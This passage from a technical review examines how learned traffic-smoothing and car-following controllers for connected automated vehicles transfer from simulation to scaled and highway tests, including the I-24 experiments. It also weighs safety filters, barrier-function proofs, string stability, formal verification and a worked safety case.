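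In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the surrounding vehicles, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. The policy trained without recordings of human drivers, yet it outperformed earlier methods on three established driving benchmarks, including scenarios recorded in real traffic. The traffic differed far more between training and testing than in most of the tests above. The result suggests that some of the failures in smaller studies come from training with too little variety rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But these vehicles rely only on what they observe and exchange no messages, so the result does not show that larger-scale training would make a connected controller robust to a poor connection.

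### Where the studies share a simulator

The table brings together which changes the policies tolerated and which simulator produced the evidence:

| Change in the test | Result | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to randomised drivers (Lin and colleagues) | failed often | SUMO |
| Randomised to high-fidelity drivers, then denser traffic (Lin and colleagues) | tolerated | SUMO with drivers from LimSim |
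| IDM to cooperative drivers (Zhang and colleagues) | failed often | the team's own |
| 100% CAVs to 25% (*Learning Eco-Driving Strategies*) | tolerated, with smaller savings | SUMO |
| Second slip road or extra lane (Zhang, Macke and colleagues) | tolerated | SUMO |
| Two intersections to nine (Yan and Wu) | tolerated, less well in heavy traffic | SUMO |
| Salt Lake City to Atlanta (Jayawardana and colleagues) | failed | SUMO |

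Five of these six studies use SUMO, mostly with IDM drivers, and three of the five come from Cathy Wu's research group at MIT. If SUMO's drivers yield too readily at a merge, every merging policy tested in SUMO benefits. Zhang and colleagues' results depend even more on one laboratory, which built the simulator, the roads and the cooperative drivers. Lin and colleagues came closest to an independent check by using drivers from LimSim, a separate simulation platform, although SUMO still ran the test. The next step would be to test a frozen policy in a simulator that its developers neither built nor used for training. This takes far less computing than training a new policy.

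## Moving from simulation to scaled cities and highways

Every test in the previous two sections ran in a simulator, where the policy usually receives exact inputs and the vehicle responds to commands at once. On a physical vehicle, brakes and motors respond late, sensors are noisy, and several computers have to exchange data in time. On a public road, human drivers also react in ways that the IDM doesn't capture.

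Some faults appear only once a vehicle is on the road. The controllers on Interstate 24 were meant to work only in the westbound lanes. Jang and colleagues first detected the direction of travel by checking whether the car's latitude had increased since the last reading. In stationary traffic, small GPS errors sometimes made the latitude appear to fall, so the check failed in the kind of traffic the controller was designed to smooth. The final version compared the car's last ten positions with a map.

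The main physical tests differ in how much of the system was real:

| | Scaled city | Four cars | 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1:25 models | Toyota RAV4s | Nissan Rogues |
| Source of the policy's inputs | motion-capture cameras | the car's own sensors | the car's own sensors and a traffic server |
| Other drivers | programs using the IDM | people | people |
| What the policy set | acceleration | acceleration, converted to a target speed | speed and gap settings of the factory ACC |
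| Amount of testing | 3 to 37 runs per policy | 3 runs on one morning | 3 mornings |

In all of these tests, the simulator had either modelled the same road or replayed recordings from it. The vehicles were new to the policy, but the traffic was broadly similar to its training traffic.

### The scaled city

The University of Delaware's scaled city has a roundabout with entrances from the north and west. When groups of cars reach both entrances at the same time, they get in each other's way. In their 2018 experiment, Jang and colleagues put a car with a learned controller at the head of each group and used IDM to drive the other five cars. In simulation, the policy learned to hold the western group back until the northern one had passed.

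The team trained one policy with exact inputs and actions. For a second policy, the simulator added random noise to every observation and acceleration. At full scale, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s for speeds and 44 m for the positions of the learned cars. The team then ran both on the model cars without retraining:

| Cars at the head of each group | Mean travel time | Longest travel time |
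|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Learned, trained without noise | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Learned, trained with noise | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

Training with noise cut the mean travel time by nearly 6% and the longest by 22%. The paper's abstract mentions only severe slowdowns under the noise-free policy, but its results section also reports collisions, some of which caused pile-ups. The collisions are not apparent from the travel times, because the noise-free policy's mean and longest times are both slightly shorter than the IDM's.

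Jang and colleagues suggest three reasons why noise helped. Action noise trains the policy not to rely on the vehicle doing exactly what it commands. Observation noise exposes the policy to a wider range of inputs, which may include some that the physical cars produce. The policy also has to learn to filter out noise, which may help because the scaled city is noisier than the simulator. The team did not test the two kinds of noise separately. The results come from only three runs per learned policy and a single baseline run, with the cars lined up in a fixed order.

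#### Training against an adversary

The follow-up, *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, tested each kind of noise separately and varied the traffic more. The northern group had two to five cars and the western group had two to eight, and the groups set off after random delays of up to four seconds.

It also introduced a trained adversary. During training, a second network could slightly alter the policy's actions, some of its observations, or both. Its reward was the negative of the policy's reward, so it learned to make the most harmful alterations it could. The researchers removed it before the physical test. The table gives the results for seven policies, with time savings relative to all-IDM traffic:

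| Noise during training | Runs | Mean travel time saved | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Random, in observations | 18 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Random, in actions | 37 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Random, in both | 26 | −9.2% | 0 |
| Adversary, in observations | 26 | 9.6% | 10 |
| Adversary, in actions | 23 | 6.4% | 0 |
| Adversary, in both | 29 | 6.3% | 0 |

The policy that saved the most time was also the only one that crashed. If each crash happened in a separate run, it crashed in 38% of its runs. The researchers report that it accelerated especially fast, which would explain both results.

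Random noise did not help this time. The policy trained without noise had no crashes and saved more time than any policy trained with random noise, while training with noise in both observations and actions made the policy hold the western group back far too long. The action noise was five times as large as in the first experiment, and the training algorithm, reward and braking limit had also changed. Together, the two experiments show that noise can help or harm transfer, so its size needs tuning.

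The adversary's advantage is also uncertain. Each row describes one trained policy, and the researchers drew the group sizes at random for each run, so a policy that happened to get smaller groups would look faster. Running every policy on the same group sizes and delays would remove this problem. For the policy with 29 crash-free runs, the 95% upper bound on the crash probability is still about 10%.

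The scaled city also leaves out much of real driving. Its cameras locate each car to within a millimetre, far more precisely than a car's own sensors could. Emergency braking is hard to study there. If accelerations shrink with the model's lengths, braking at 3 m/s² on a road corresponds to 0.12 m/s² in the model, which is far below the limit of tyre grip.

### From recorded drives to four cars

Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, built their simulator from 60 westbound drives on Interstate 24, recorded in an instrumented car over 772 km and 8.8 hours. In the one-lane simulator, one CAV and five IDM vehicles followed the replayed drives, and the IDM settings amplified waves below 18 m/s.

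The instrumented car also recorded the vehicle ahead of it, but the team didn't use those traces as leaders because they include cut-ins by other drivers. Those cut-ins depend partly on the gap the instrumented car left, so a policy that keeps a different gap would provoke different ones.

The policy's inputs were the CAV's speed, the leader's speed and the gap between them, and its reward counted only the CAV's fuel use, not that of the vehicles behind it. In simulated congestion, the vehicles travelled 11% further per gallon on average than with an IDM vehicle in the CAV's place, equivalent to about 10% less fuel over the same distance.

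That gain was measured on the training data, because the team trained on all the recordings. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Sim to Real*, a longer account of the project, that the data are more than enough to prevent overfitting because the network is small and has few inputs. That is plausible, but the team could have tested it with little extra work by scoring the policy on ten drives kept out of training.

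#### The road test

Before taking the controller onto the busy highway, the team tested it in stages:

1. The software drove a simulated car behind leaders with simple speed profiles.
2. A physical car followed a virtual leader, so a mistake could cause only a virtual crash.
3. On a quiet road, the controller told a human driver what to do, and the driver could refuse.
4. The controller drove the car itself on a quiet road.

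In August 2021, the team drove a line of 11 vehicles on the highway, four of them CAVs and seven with human drivers. The team used the learned controller for three runs, all on one day. Other drivers cut in and out of the line. The team describes all three runs as safe and smooth.

Afterwards, the team ran the controller in the simulator behind the leaders recorded during the test. The simulated and real cars had similar speeds, and both kept a time headway of about three seconds. The speeds are weak evidence, since any vehicle that stays behind a leader will roughly match its speed. The headways are more informative because they show that the physical car followed its leader as intended under the policy.

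The reported 8% improvement in the CAV's fuel economy was calculated from this replay, not measured on the road. The replay compares the learned controller with IDM, both simulated behind the same recorded leader. It assumes that other drivers would have cut in at the same moments whichever controller was driving. There was little congestion that day, and Lichtle and colleagues say conclusive fuel results would need more days of testing.

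### One hundred cars

In November 2022, a larger team tested 100 cars on the same highway. Few cars accept acceleration commands from added hardware, so the team had the policy adjust the factory ACC instead. Jang and colleagues trained the policy in the one-lane simulator with an approximate model of the ACC. This time they held out some recorded leaders for evaluation, and they added a model of lane changes to test robustness.

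The controller used one policy for speeds below 60 mph (27 m/s) and another for higher speeds. The second policy was needed because the low-speed policy reduced the average speed in simulated free-flowing traffic by 28% or 34%, depending on how the server chose its target speeds. In simulations with 4% of vehicles automated, the combined controller reduced fuel use per mile by about 3% at a bottleneck and 17% to 23% in a stop-and-go wave, but did not reduce it in free-flowing traffic. The expected saving on the road therefore depends heavily on traffic conditions.

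#### What limited the policy

A trained driver sat in every car. The policy could choose among only three gap settings, equivalent to headways of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 s. After complaints from drivers, the team also limited the speed setting in two steps:

1. The setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second.
2. The result then had to lie between 20 and 73 mph.

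Below 15 mph (6.7 m/s), these limits fixed the speed setting at 20 mph regardless of the policy's output, so the policy could change only the gap setting. At 10 mph, for example, the first step capped the speed setting at 15 mph, and the second raised it to 20 mph. The test therefore gives almost no evidence about learned speed control in a slow-moving queue.

The rest of the system also changed during the week:

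| Day | Cars with the learned controller | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, with more than 80 others on ordinary ACC | slow ACC response, faulty direction check, missing server data |
| Tuesday | 8 | bad weather kept the main fleet off the road |
| Wednesday | more than 80 | server offline for about ten minutes, some direction errors |
| Thursday | more than 80 | server slow or unresponsive |
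| Friday | 100 | none listed |

Friday was the only day with the full fleet and no listed faults. The failures on Wednesday and Thursday are still useful, because a deployed system will sometimes lose its server. But results that combine the three days mix normal and degraded operation.

### What the cameras recorded

The I-24 MOTION system recorded traffic with 276 cameras and produced about 600,000 vehicle traces each morning. These are fragments averaging 18 s and 311 m, because the system often loses a vehicle and starts a new trace. The test cars account for about 1% of the data points across both directions and four hours a day, so their share was probably higher during the westbound rush hour.

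Jang and colleagues analysed traffic from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. For every vehicle, they calculated the distance to the nearest test car ahead that had its controller switched on. Vehicles closer behind a test car drove more slowly on average, varied less in speed and used less fuel per second. The fuel figures are estimates based on each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

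They also examined one hour of Friday's data, using only speeds below 23 m/s. They plotted speed against acceleration and measured the spread of the points by the determinant of their covariance matrix, which was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind. The area the points cover scales with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

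The team would expect these patterns if the controllers damped waves. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that further analysis could change them.

### Why a highway result is hard to read

Nobody knows how the same traffic would have behaved without the controllers. Jang and colleagues therefore compare vehicles near the test cars with vehicles far from them, but the two groups may have differed even without the controllers.

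If a test car passes each point on the road every 30 s, the test cars are 900 m apart in traffic moving at 30 m/s and 240 m apart in traffic moving at 8 m/s. In the slower traffic, no vehicle can be more than 240 m behind a test car, so observations from farther back come only from the faster traffic. Average speed would therefore rise with distance behind a test car even if the controllers had no effect.

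The smaller variation in speed near test cars is harder to explain this way, because mixing slow and fast traffic usually increases variation. But drivers may have switched the controller off in difficult traffic, so that cars with it on were in calmer traffic. Comparing only vehicles in the same lane, at the same time and in traffic of similar density would reduce both problems.

The fuel result has a simpler weakness. Fuel per kilometre would be a better measure than fuel per second, because a slower car generally burns less fuel per second but also covers less distance. If vehicles near a test car drive 10% more slowly and burn 5% less per second, they use nearly 6% more fuel per kilometre (0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.056).

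#### Few days and changing demand

The analysis has only three independent observations for a claim about mornings in general, although each distance band contains more than 2.5 million data points. Vehicles in the same wave slow down together, and all traffic on one morning shares the same weather and demand. Suppose the fuel saving averaged 5% over three mornings, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between them. The 95% margin of error would be 4.30 × 3/√3, or about 7.4 points, so the result would be compatible with no saving.

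Comparing days with and without the controllers avoids the problem of distance but needs many days. If fuel use per kilometre varies by 10% from morning to morning (one standard deviation) and the controllers save 5%, a standard sample-size formula gives

mornings needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63

for an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Jang and colleagues reject day-to-day comparison as a way to measure the energy effect, because traffic differed too much between days. They do compare the spread of speeds and accelerations on Tuesday and Friday, but note that Tuesday's bad weather may have affected the result. Tuesday was also not entirely free of learned controllers, since the team's schedule lists eight experimental cars.

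A better design would switch the learned controllers on and off at random within each morning, perhaps every half hour, and discard the minutes after each switch while the traffic adjusts. During the off periods, the same cars would stay on the road with ordinary ACC. Adding 100 cars to a highway increases demand, and ACC itself may affect traffic, so having both present throughout would isolate what the learned settings add.

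### Better flow and safe control

Even a perfect measurement of fuel use or speed variation would reveal little about the controller's safety. If the policy made a bad decision, the ACC and the driver could still prevent a collision, and the traffic data would look much the same as after a good decision. On Monday, for example, the speed setting defaulted to 59 mph when a car had stopped. An ACC speed setting is only a maximum, so the car would still have waited behind a stationary leader. If the leader had changed lanes, the error could have made the car accelerate towards whatever was ahead.

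A safety analysis therefore needs logs of the policy's raw output, the setting after the limits are applied, the ACC's response and every intervention by the driver. A tester could then count how often the policy's output was unsafe and identify which part of the system corrected it. The tester could use the camera data to check separately whether near misses became rarer behind the test cars, since smoother traffic might reduce them but does not guarantee it.

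The distances are also far too short to give a useful bound on the crash rate. Four cars covering the 14.5 km stretch three times drive about 174 km. For the larger test, suppose all 100 cars drove at 50 km/h for three hours on each of the three mornings, spending half that time in the westbound lanes. The controller would then have been active for 22,500 km. Even with no crashes in that distance, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be one per 7,500 km, or two a year for someone who drives 15,000 km annually.

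## Adding safety filters, proofs and a safety case

Neither the Interstate 24 drives nor simulated runs can show that a physical car with a learned controller rarely crashes, so developers add safeguards and other evidence. They can add a safety filter, a rule that blocks the policy's dangerous actions before they reach the brakes, or prove how the controller behaves under stated conditions. They can then write a safety case, which explains how all the evidence supports a claim about safety. Filters and proofs rest on assumptions, and a zero-shot test is a good way to find out which assumptions fail.

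### A filter for following

The Nashville failsafe was a simple safety filter, which braked when a version of TTC fell too low. A more systematic design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that stays at zero or above as long as the vehicle is in a state that counts as safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall as it approaches zero. For a follower, one choice is

h = gap − 2 m − 1 s × own speed

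which is the distance left over after a 2 m standstill gap and one second of travel. The gap changes at a rate equal to the leader's speed minus the follower's own speed, and accelerating increases the distance that the follower needs. Therefore

rate of change of h = leader's speed − own speed − 1 s × acceleration

If the filter keeps this rate at or above −0.5h per second, h can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Rearranging gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

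acceleration ≤ (leader's speed − own speed + 0.5h) / 1 s

For a car travelling at 15 m/s with a 20 m gap to a leader travelling at 10 m/s, h is 3 m and the acceleration limit is −3.5 m/s². The filter doesn't change a proposed acceleration of −5 m/s² from the policy, but it replaces a proposed −1 m/s² with −3.5 m/s². If the leader is travelling at 5 m/s instead, the limit becomes −8.5 m/s². A car that can brake at only 6 m/s² cannot brake that hard, so the guarantee no longer holds.

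A crash does not necessarily follow. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, worked out exactly when a follower can still stay clear of its leader, assuming that both respond instantly and have the same braking limit b:

gap − minimum distance − max(0, (own speed² − leader's speed²) / (2b)) ≥ 0

They designed their controller for automated pods on rails, which may join a line of much faster pods. With b = 6 m/s² and a minimum distance of 2 m, the left side is 1.3 m for the car behind the leader when the leader is travelling at 5 m/s. Full braking would therefore still prevent a collision, even if the leader also braked fully. But if the follower's brakes took half a second to respond, it would travel another 7.5 m and hit the leader.

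### When the filter runs out of braking

The barrier condition also has a more serious fault in that it accounts only for how fast h is changing now. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 32 m, so h is zero. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill. The follower's policy never brakes, so the filter has to do all the braking. The follower's brakes respond instantly but cannot exceed 6 m/s².

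| Time | Leader's speed | Own speed | Gap | Braking the filter requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 32 m | 0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 26 m/s | 29.1 m/s | 31.1 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 27.1 m/s | 29.1 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 18.9 m/s | 24.9 m/s | 26.9 m | 6 m/s² |
| 2 s | 14 m/s | 21.2 m/s | 22.9 m | 7.4 m/s² |

From 1.4 s onwards the car brakes as hard as it can, but it still hits the stationary leader at about 5.4 m/s. If it had braked fully from the start, it would have stopped 13 m behind the leader. The filter satisfied its condition at every moment until the brakes reached their limit, by which point the car could no longer stop in time.

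What this filter lacks is recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if an allowed action exists now, one will also exist at every later step. Until someone has shown this, h is only a candidate barrier function. Here, replacing the one-second rule with stopping distances solves the problem:

h = gap − 2 m − (own speed² / (2 × 6) − leader's speed² / (2 × 8))

The filter sets the bracket to zero when it is negative. While the bracket is positive and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², h changes at a rate of −own speed × (1 + acceleration/6). Full braking makes that rate zero, so the follower can always stop h from falling by braking fully. In the example, h starts at 11.25 m. If a message reports without delay that the leader is braking, the filter immediately requires the follower to brake at 4.9 m/s², whereas the earlier version required no braking.

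### Barrier functions for many vehicles

Two 2026 papers apply barrier functions to groups of CAVs that steer as well as brake. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, built a filter with recursive feasibility for roundabouts and intersections. Every tenth of a second it works as follows:

1. It predicts what would happen if the vehicle took the proposed action once and all vehicles then braked to a standstill along their routes.
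2. It finds the smallest clearance in that prediction.
3. It changes the proposed action as little as possible, while preventing this smallest clearance from shrinking by more than a set fraction per step.

If braking to a standstill was safe at one step, it remains available at the next, so the filter never runs out of allowed actions. The team tested it with ten deliberately unsafe policies, on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection in Aachen. Each policy drove on the map where it had trained and on the other, which it had never seen. There were 60 one-minute runs per filter:

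| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | not applicable |
| Same geometry, but a one-step condition | 0.61 | 60 | not reported |
| Braking prediction with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Full braking whenever the proposed action fails the check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

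The fixed-horizon filter and the team's own filter had the same number of collisions, but in 14 of its 60 runs the fixed-horizon filter let vehicles reach states from which the planned braking was no longer safe. None of those runs ended in a crash, so counting only collisions would have missed the difference. Vehicles using the five filters with a one-step condition collided between 0.25 and 1.22 times per kilometre, each time after a step in which the filter allowed no action.

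The proof makes three assumptions. First, the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts between checks. Second, they start in a state from which they can avoid a collision, and they can still do so after each new vehicle arrives. Third, every vehicle is a CAV that shares its position, speed and route without delay or loss, so the proof does not cover traffic with human drivers.

The filter keeps vehicles 10 cm apart, and at the 50 km/h speed limit a vehicle travels 1.4 m between checks. A position that arrives one step late is therefore wrong by about 14 times the clearance. A zero-shot test could add a single human driver, delay every message by one step, or simulate the motion between checks to see whether vehicles touch.

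After training the policies further on the roundabout map, Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles there with filtered CAVs. The CAVs drove 115 km without a collision and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 s. At 95% confidence, that distance rules out only crash rates above about one per 38 km, so nearly all the support for safety comes from the proof.

The CAVs saved time by entering the roundabout in shorter gaps than human drivers did. They usually entered ahead of a circulating vehicle if it was more than 1.4 s away, whereas human drivers usually waited unless it was more than 3.9 s away. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it permits any entry that keeps the required clearance, even if the other vehicle has to brake.

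The second paper, *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026), uses a barrier condition only as a training reward. The policy loses reward when its actions break the condition, but nothing corrects those actions. The policies were tested in a simulated intersection with model-sized vehicles. The score adds a point for each vehicle that reaches its exit and subtracts one for each collision, with a small deduction for discomfort. The best policy trained with the barrier reward scored 8.5, and the best trained with a TTC penalty scored 7.7.

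Xu and colleagues later tested a similar one-step reward on the Aachen maps, without a filter. It led to fewer collisions than a TTC penalty on the training map (0.71 per kilometre against 0.86) but more on the unseen map (1.61 against 1.27). A reward that used the full braking prediction led to the fewest collisions on both maps, but the rate was still about twelve times as high on the unseen map (0.59) as on the training map (0.05).

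### Who avoided the crash

Consider a policy that has learned nothing and always requests maximum acceleration. With the first filter in this section, the car would accelerate at the filter's limit whenever that was lower than the request:

acceleration = 0.5 × (gap − 2 m − 1 s × own speed) + (leader's speed − own speed)

This is the linear following rule used earlier as a comparison controller, without the term for the leader's acceleration. The car would follow a leader that drives moderately, smoothly and at about a one-second headway, and would never hit it. A collision-free record with a filter therefore doesn't show that the policy can drive.

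As in the highway tests, separating the two takes a log of both the policy's output and the car's response. Here the log should also record h and the filter's limit at every step, and flag any step where that limit was beyond the brakes. Running the same leaders and seeds again with the filter off shows what the policy would have done alone. In this invented example, all three policies have the same record with the filter on:

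| Policy | Crashes with filter | Crashes without filter | Steps the filter changed | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.1% | 0.4 m/s² |
| Brakes late | 0 of 300 | 45 of 300 | 2% | 5 m/s² |
| Always accelerates | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 95% | 9 m/s² |

The late-braking policy is corrected in only 2% of time steps, but those steps fall in the few seconds when the leader is braking. As with TTC, a share of time steps can hide brief danger, so it is better to report how many braking events needed a correction and how large the corrections were.

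Running the policy without the filter is easy in a simulator but dangerous on a road, so the filter has to stay on in a physical car. This makes the log harder to interpret. After the filter's first correction, the car is in a state the policy would not have reached by itself, so later entries do not show whether the policy would have recovered or crashed.

In simulation, Xu and Alrifaee calculated the filter's correction at each step but carried out the policy's own action. Their intervention measure, based on the size of the correction, was 1.3% for their best policy, 1.9% for the best one trained with a TTC penalty and 10.0% for the best one trained to keep its distance. The comparison somewhat favours their own policy, because it was trained on the kind of condition that the measure uses.

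A falling intervention rate can show that a policy is improving. Xu and colleagues trained their unsafe policies further with the filter on, and penalised them whenever it intervened. The share of actions that the filter changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. With the filter off, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. However, they later tested the policies on the same maps used for this training, so the improvement is not a zero-shot result.

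Filters can also turn collisions into other failures. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) trained three policies to move a CAV from a lane shared with human drivers into a line of CAVs in the next lane. A separate rule blocked the lane change if TTC to a vehicle in the new lane was under 2 s. In heavy traffic, 0.0% to 0.1% of attempts ended in a collision, but the CAV abandoned 2.8% to 8.3%. Some of the abandoned attempts would have succeeded with little time to spare. Reporting only the collision rate would omit most of the filter's effect, including what happens to a CAV that has to stay in its lane.

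### Proving string stability

A filter that keeps one car safe may still let speed disturbances grow along a line of cars. Engineers can check a linear controller for this with algebra, but a neural network that sets the acceleration directly has no simple formula to check. *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control* (Yi, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore uses the network only to choose the three constants of the linear CACC rule given earlier: kₓ for the gap error, kᵥ for the speed difference and kₐ for the leader's acceleration.

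The network picks new values for them in every control cycle. A second program then checks whether they satisfy a condition for string stability and, if they don't, searches nearby values for a set that does. For slow oscillations, the condition requires

kₓ × (kₓT² + 2kᵥT + 2kₐ − 2) ≥ 0

where T is the desired time headway. The first filter in this section, used as a controller, has kₓ = 0.5, kᵥ = 1, kₐ = 0 and T = 1 s. The expression is then 0.25, so slow oscillations do not grow. With instant brakes, this controller damps oscillations of every period.

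But real brakes respond gradually. If they take more than 0.5 s to reach 63% of the commanded braking, the same controller is no longer string stable. Faghihian and colleagues measured 1.1 s on a Ford Mustang, and with that response time an oscillation with a period of about 6 s grows by roughly 75% from each car to the next. A proof that assumes brakes respond instantly can therefore be correct and still not apply to the car.

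Yi and colleagues trained on 900 pairs of vehicles from the I-80 recordings and tested on 386 others. The constants met the condition at every step of the test. In 98% of cases, the follower's accelerations were smaller overall than the leader's. Most exceptions were runs that began with an unusually large gap, which the follower had to speed up to close. These runs do not contradict the proof, which covers only disturbances that arrive during steady following.

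The team then simulated ten CAVs behind a leader that braked at up to 7.6 m/s². Each vehicle's accelerations were between 45% and 86% as large as those of the vehicle ahead. Multiplying these ratios shows that the tenth CAV's accelerations were about 3% as large as the leader's. In a line of 100, every ratio remained below 1. This is encouraging because the braking was deliberately severe, but the leader never braked harder than its followers could, since their limit was also 7.6 m/s².

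Several parts of the proof need testing in unfamiliar traffic:

- The algebra treats the three constants as fixed, although the network resets them in every cycle. In steady following the errors are close to zero, so changing the constants has little effect. In hard braking the errors are large, and the proof no longer covers what happens.
- If the search finds no suitable constants, the controller uses the original ones. This did not happen in the published test, but an unseen leader might cause it, so the log should record each failed search.
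- The proof assumes that a message about the leader's acceleration takes 0.2 s to arrive. A test could raise this to 0.5 s or drop several messages in a row.

The derivation also assumes that none of the constants is negative, but the paper's parameter table allows each to range from −2 to 2. With kₓ = −0.5, kᵥ = 0.5, kₐ = 0 and the paper's headway of 1.1 s, the expression above is about +0.75, so these values pass. Yet a car using them would accelerate when it was too close to its leader. Training should discourage such values, but a separate check that kₓ is positive would rule them out.

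The results also don't show that string stability required learning. The comparison CACC controller had fixed constants that never met the condition. A linear controller with fixed constants that do meet it would be a fairer comparison and would simplify the proof, because the constants wouldn't change during the drive.

### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification takes on the harder problem of proving something about a network that sets the acceleration directly. A simulated run follows one starting state, but verification calculates what the network can do from every state in a chosen region. This invented network, far smaller than a real one, shows the idea. It receives the gap in metres and the closing speed in m/s, and calculates

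A = max(0, closing speed − 0.1 × gap)

B = max(0, 0.2 × gap − closing speed)

acceleration = 0.5B − A

Suppose the gap is between 20 and 22 m and the closing speed is between 5 and 6 m/s. Then A is between 2.8 and 4, and B is zero. The network therefore brakes at between 2.8 and 4 m/s² in all these states, which no number of separate runs could establish.

The verification program then calculates how the whole region changes over time. If the leader holds its speed for a tenth of a second, the gap ends up between about 19.4 and 21.5 m and the closing speed between 4.6 and 5.7 m/s. The program feeds these ranges back into the network and repeats the calculation. If no range includes a gap of zero, the follower cannot hit the leader from any of the original states during the period covered.

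The ranges usually become too wide because the program combines the shortest gap with the highest closing speed, even when the two cannot occur together. After many steps, the ranges may include a collision that could never happen, so a failed proof is not evidence of a crash. Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces gives tighter ranges, but a large network with many inputs may need far too many pieces.

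A proof of this kind holds only for its starting region, its time limit, its model of the car and the leader behaviour it assumes. If it assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 2 m/s², a crash behind a leader braking at 8 m/s² does not contradict it. A crash within the proof's limits means that the calculation contains an error or that the tested system differs from the verified one. For example, the car's software might scale the gap differently from the verified network. It is therefore worth testing inside the proven limits as well as outside them.

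A filter can make collision avoidance easier to prove. If the filter is valid and can always override the network, the proof only has to cover the filter's short formula, whatever the network outputs. Safety then depends on the filter's measurements and braking limits, which track tests can check.

### A worked safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. It starts with a top claim that states where and how the system will operate, then divides this into smaller claims that a reviewer can examine. Suppose a team wants to claim that its car, with a learned controller and a filter, is acceptably unlikely to hit the vehicle ahead in one lane of a dry motorway at up to 30 m/s. The controller has passed both the hard-braking test and the queue test. An invented case might look like this:

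| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time behind a leader that brakes hard | 300 different unseen leaders, no crashes | no leader changes lanes to reveal a stopped car |
| It copes with a queue | 300 different unseen queue profiles, no crashes | no other driver cuts in |
| The policy brakes in time without help | intervention logs and runs with the filter off | simulation only |
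| The filter always has enough braking | proof for a follower that brakes at 6 m/s² and a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² | assumes instant brakes and exact measurements |
| The simulated car behaves like the real one | track tests of braking and sensing | new tyres, dry road |
| Late or lost messages do not cause a crash | none | needs tests with realistic interruptions |
| Hard braking by a leader is rare enough | recordings of ordinary driving | human drivers may keep different gaps |
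| The team has found the important hazards | expert review and automated search | the list may be incomplete |

The two scenario tests directly support the first two claims, each with an upper bound of about 1% on the crash probability per event. They add little support for most of the other claims, so a team that presented only those tests would leave most of the argument unstated.

The claims also depend on one another. In rain, the car might brake at only 4 m/s² while a leader with better tyres manages 6 m/s². If both are travelling at 30 m/s, the filter's formula still accepts a gap of about 21 m, but the car needs nearly 40 m even if its brakes act instantly. The proof is valid, but it assumes braking figures that are wrong for a wet road. The top claim therefore has to exclude rain, and the car needs a reliable way to detect rain and stop using the controller.

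The team can close a gap in the safety case by gathering evidence or by claiming less. It has no evidence about lost messages, so it could test interruptions of different lengths. Or it could make the car always keep a following distance that is safe without messages, so that the safety case no longer depends on a radio link. The longer distance would reduce road capacity somewhat.

#### Unseen and unknown hazards

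ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a controller works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers try to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and to discover unknown hazardous ones.

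A hazard that is unseen by the policy may still be known to the tester. For example, a hard-braking leader may be new to the policy, but the tester who wrote its speed profile knew about it, so passing that test supports a claim about a known hazard. To look for hazards it has not anticipated, the team needs other methods, such as the automated search for failures described earlier or a review of unusual events in road data. If the team keeps finding new kinds of failure this way, the last claim in the table is weak, however many runs the car has passed.

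#### Rules for simulation and automated driving

Most of the evidence in the invented case comes from a simulator, so a reviewer also has to judge the simulator. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes a scheme for doing this, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, announced in November 2026. It covers how well the simulation performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue more quickly, and with less consensus, than a full international standard.

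All three would matter for the car-following controller. A reviewer would assess the simulator's performance by comparing simulated with measured braking, and the process by examining how developers control changes to the code. For usage, the reviewer would ask whether the team had relied on the simulator outside the conditions in which it had been checked, such as using a brake model fitted to gentle stops for an emergency stop. The team could still test a badly chosen set of lead vehicles in a qualified simulator, so the scheme does not replace a review of the scenarios.

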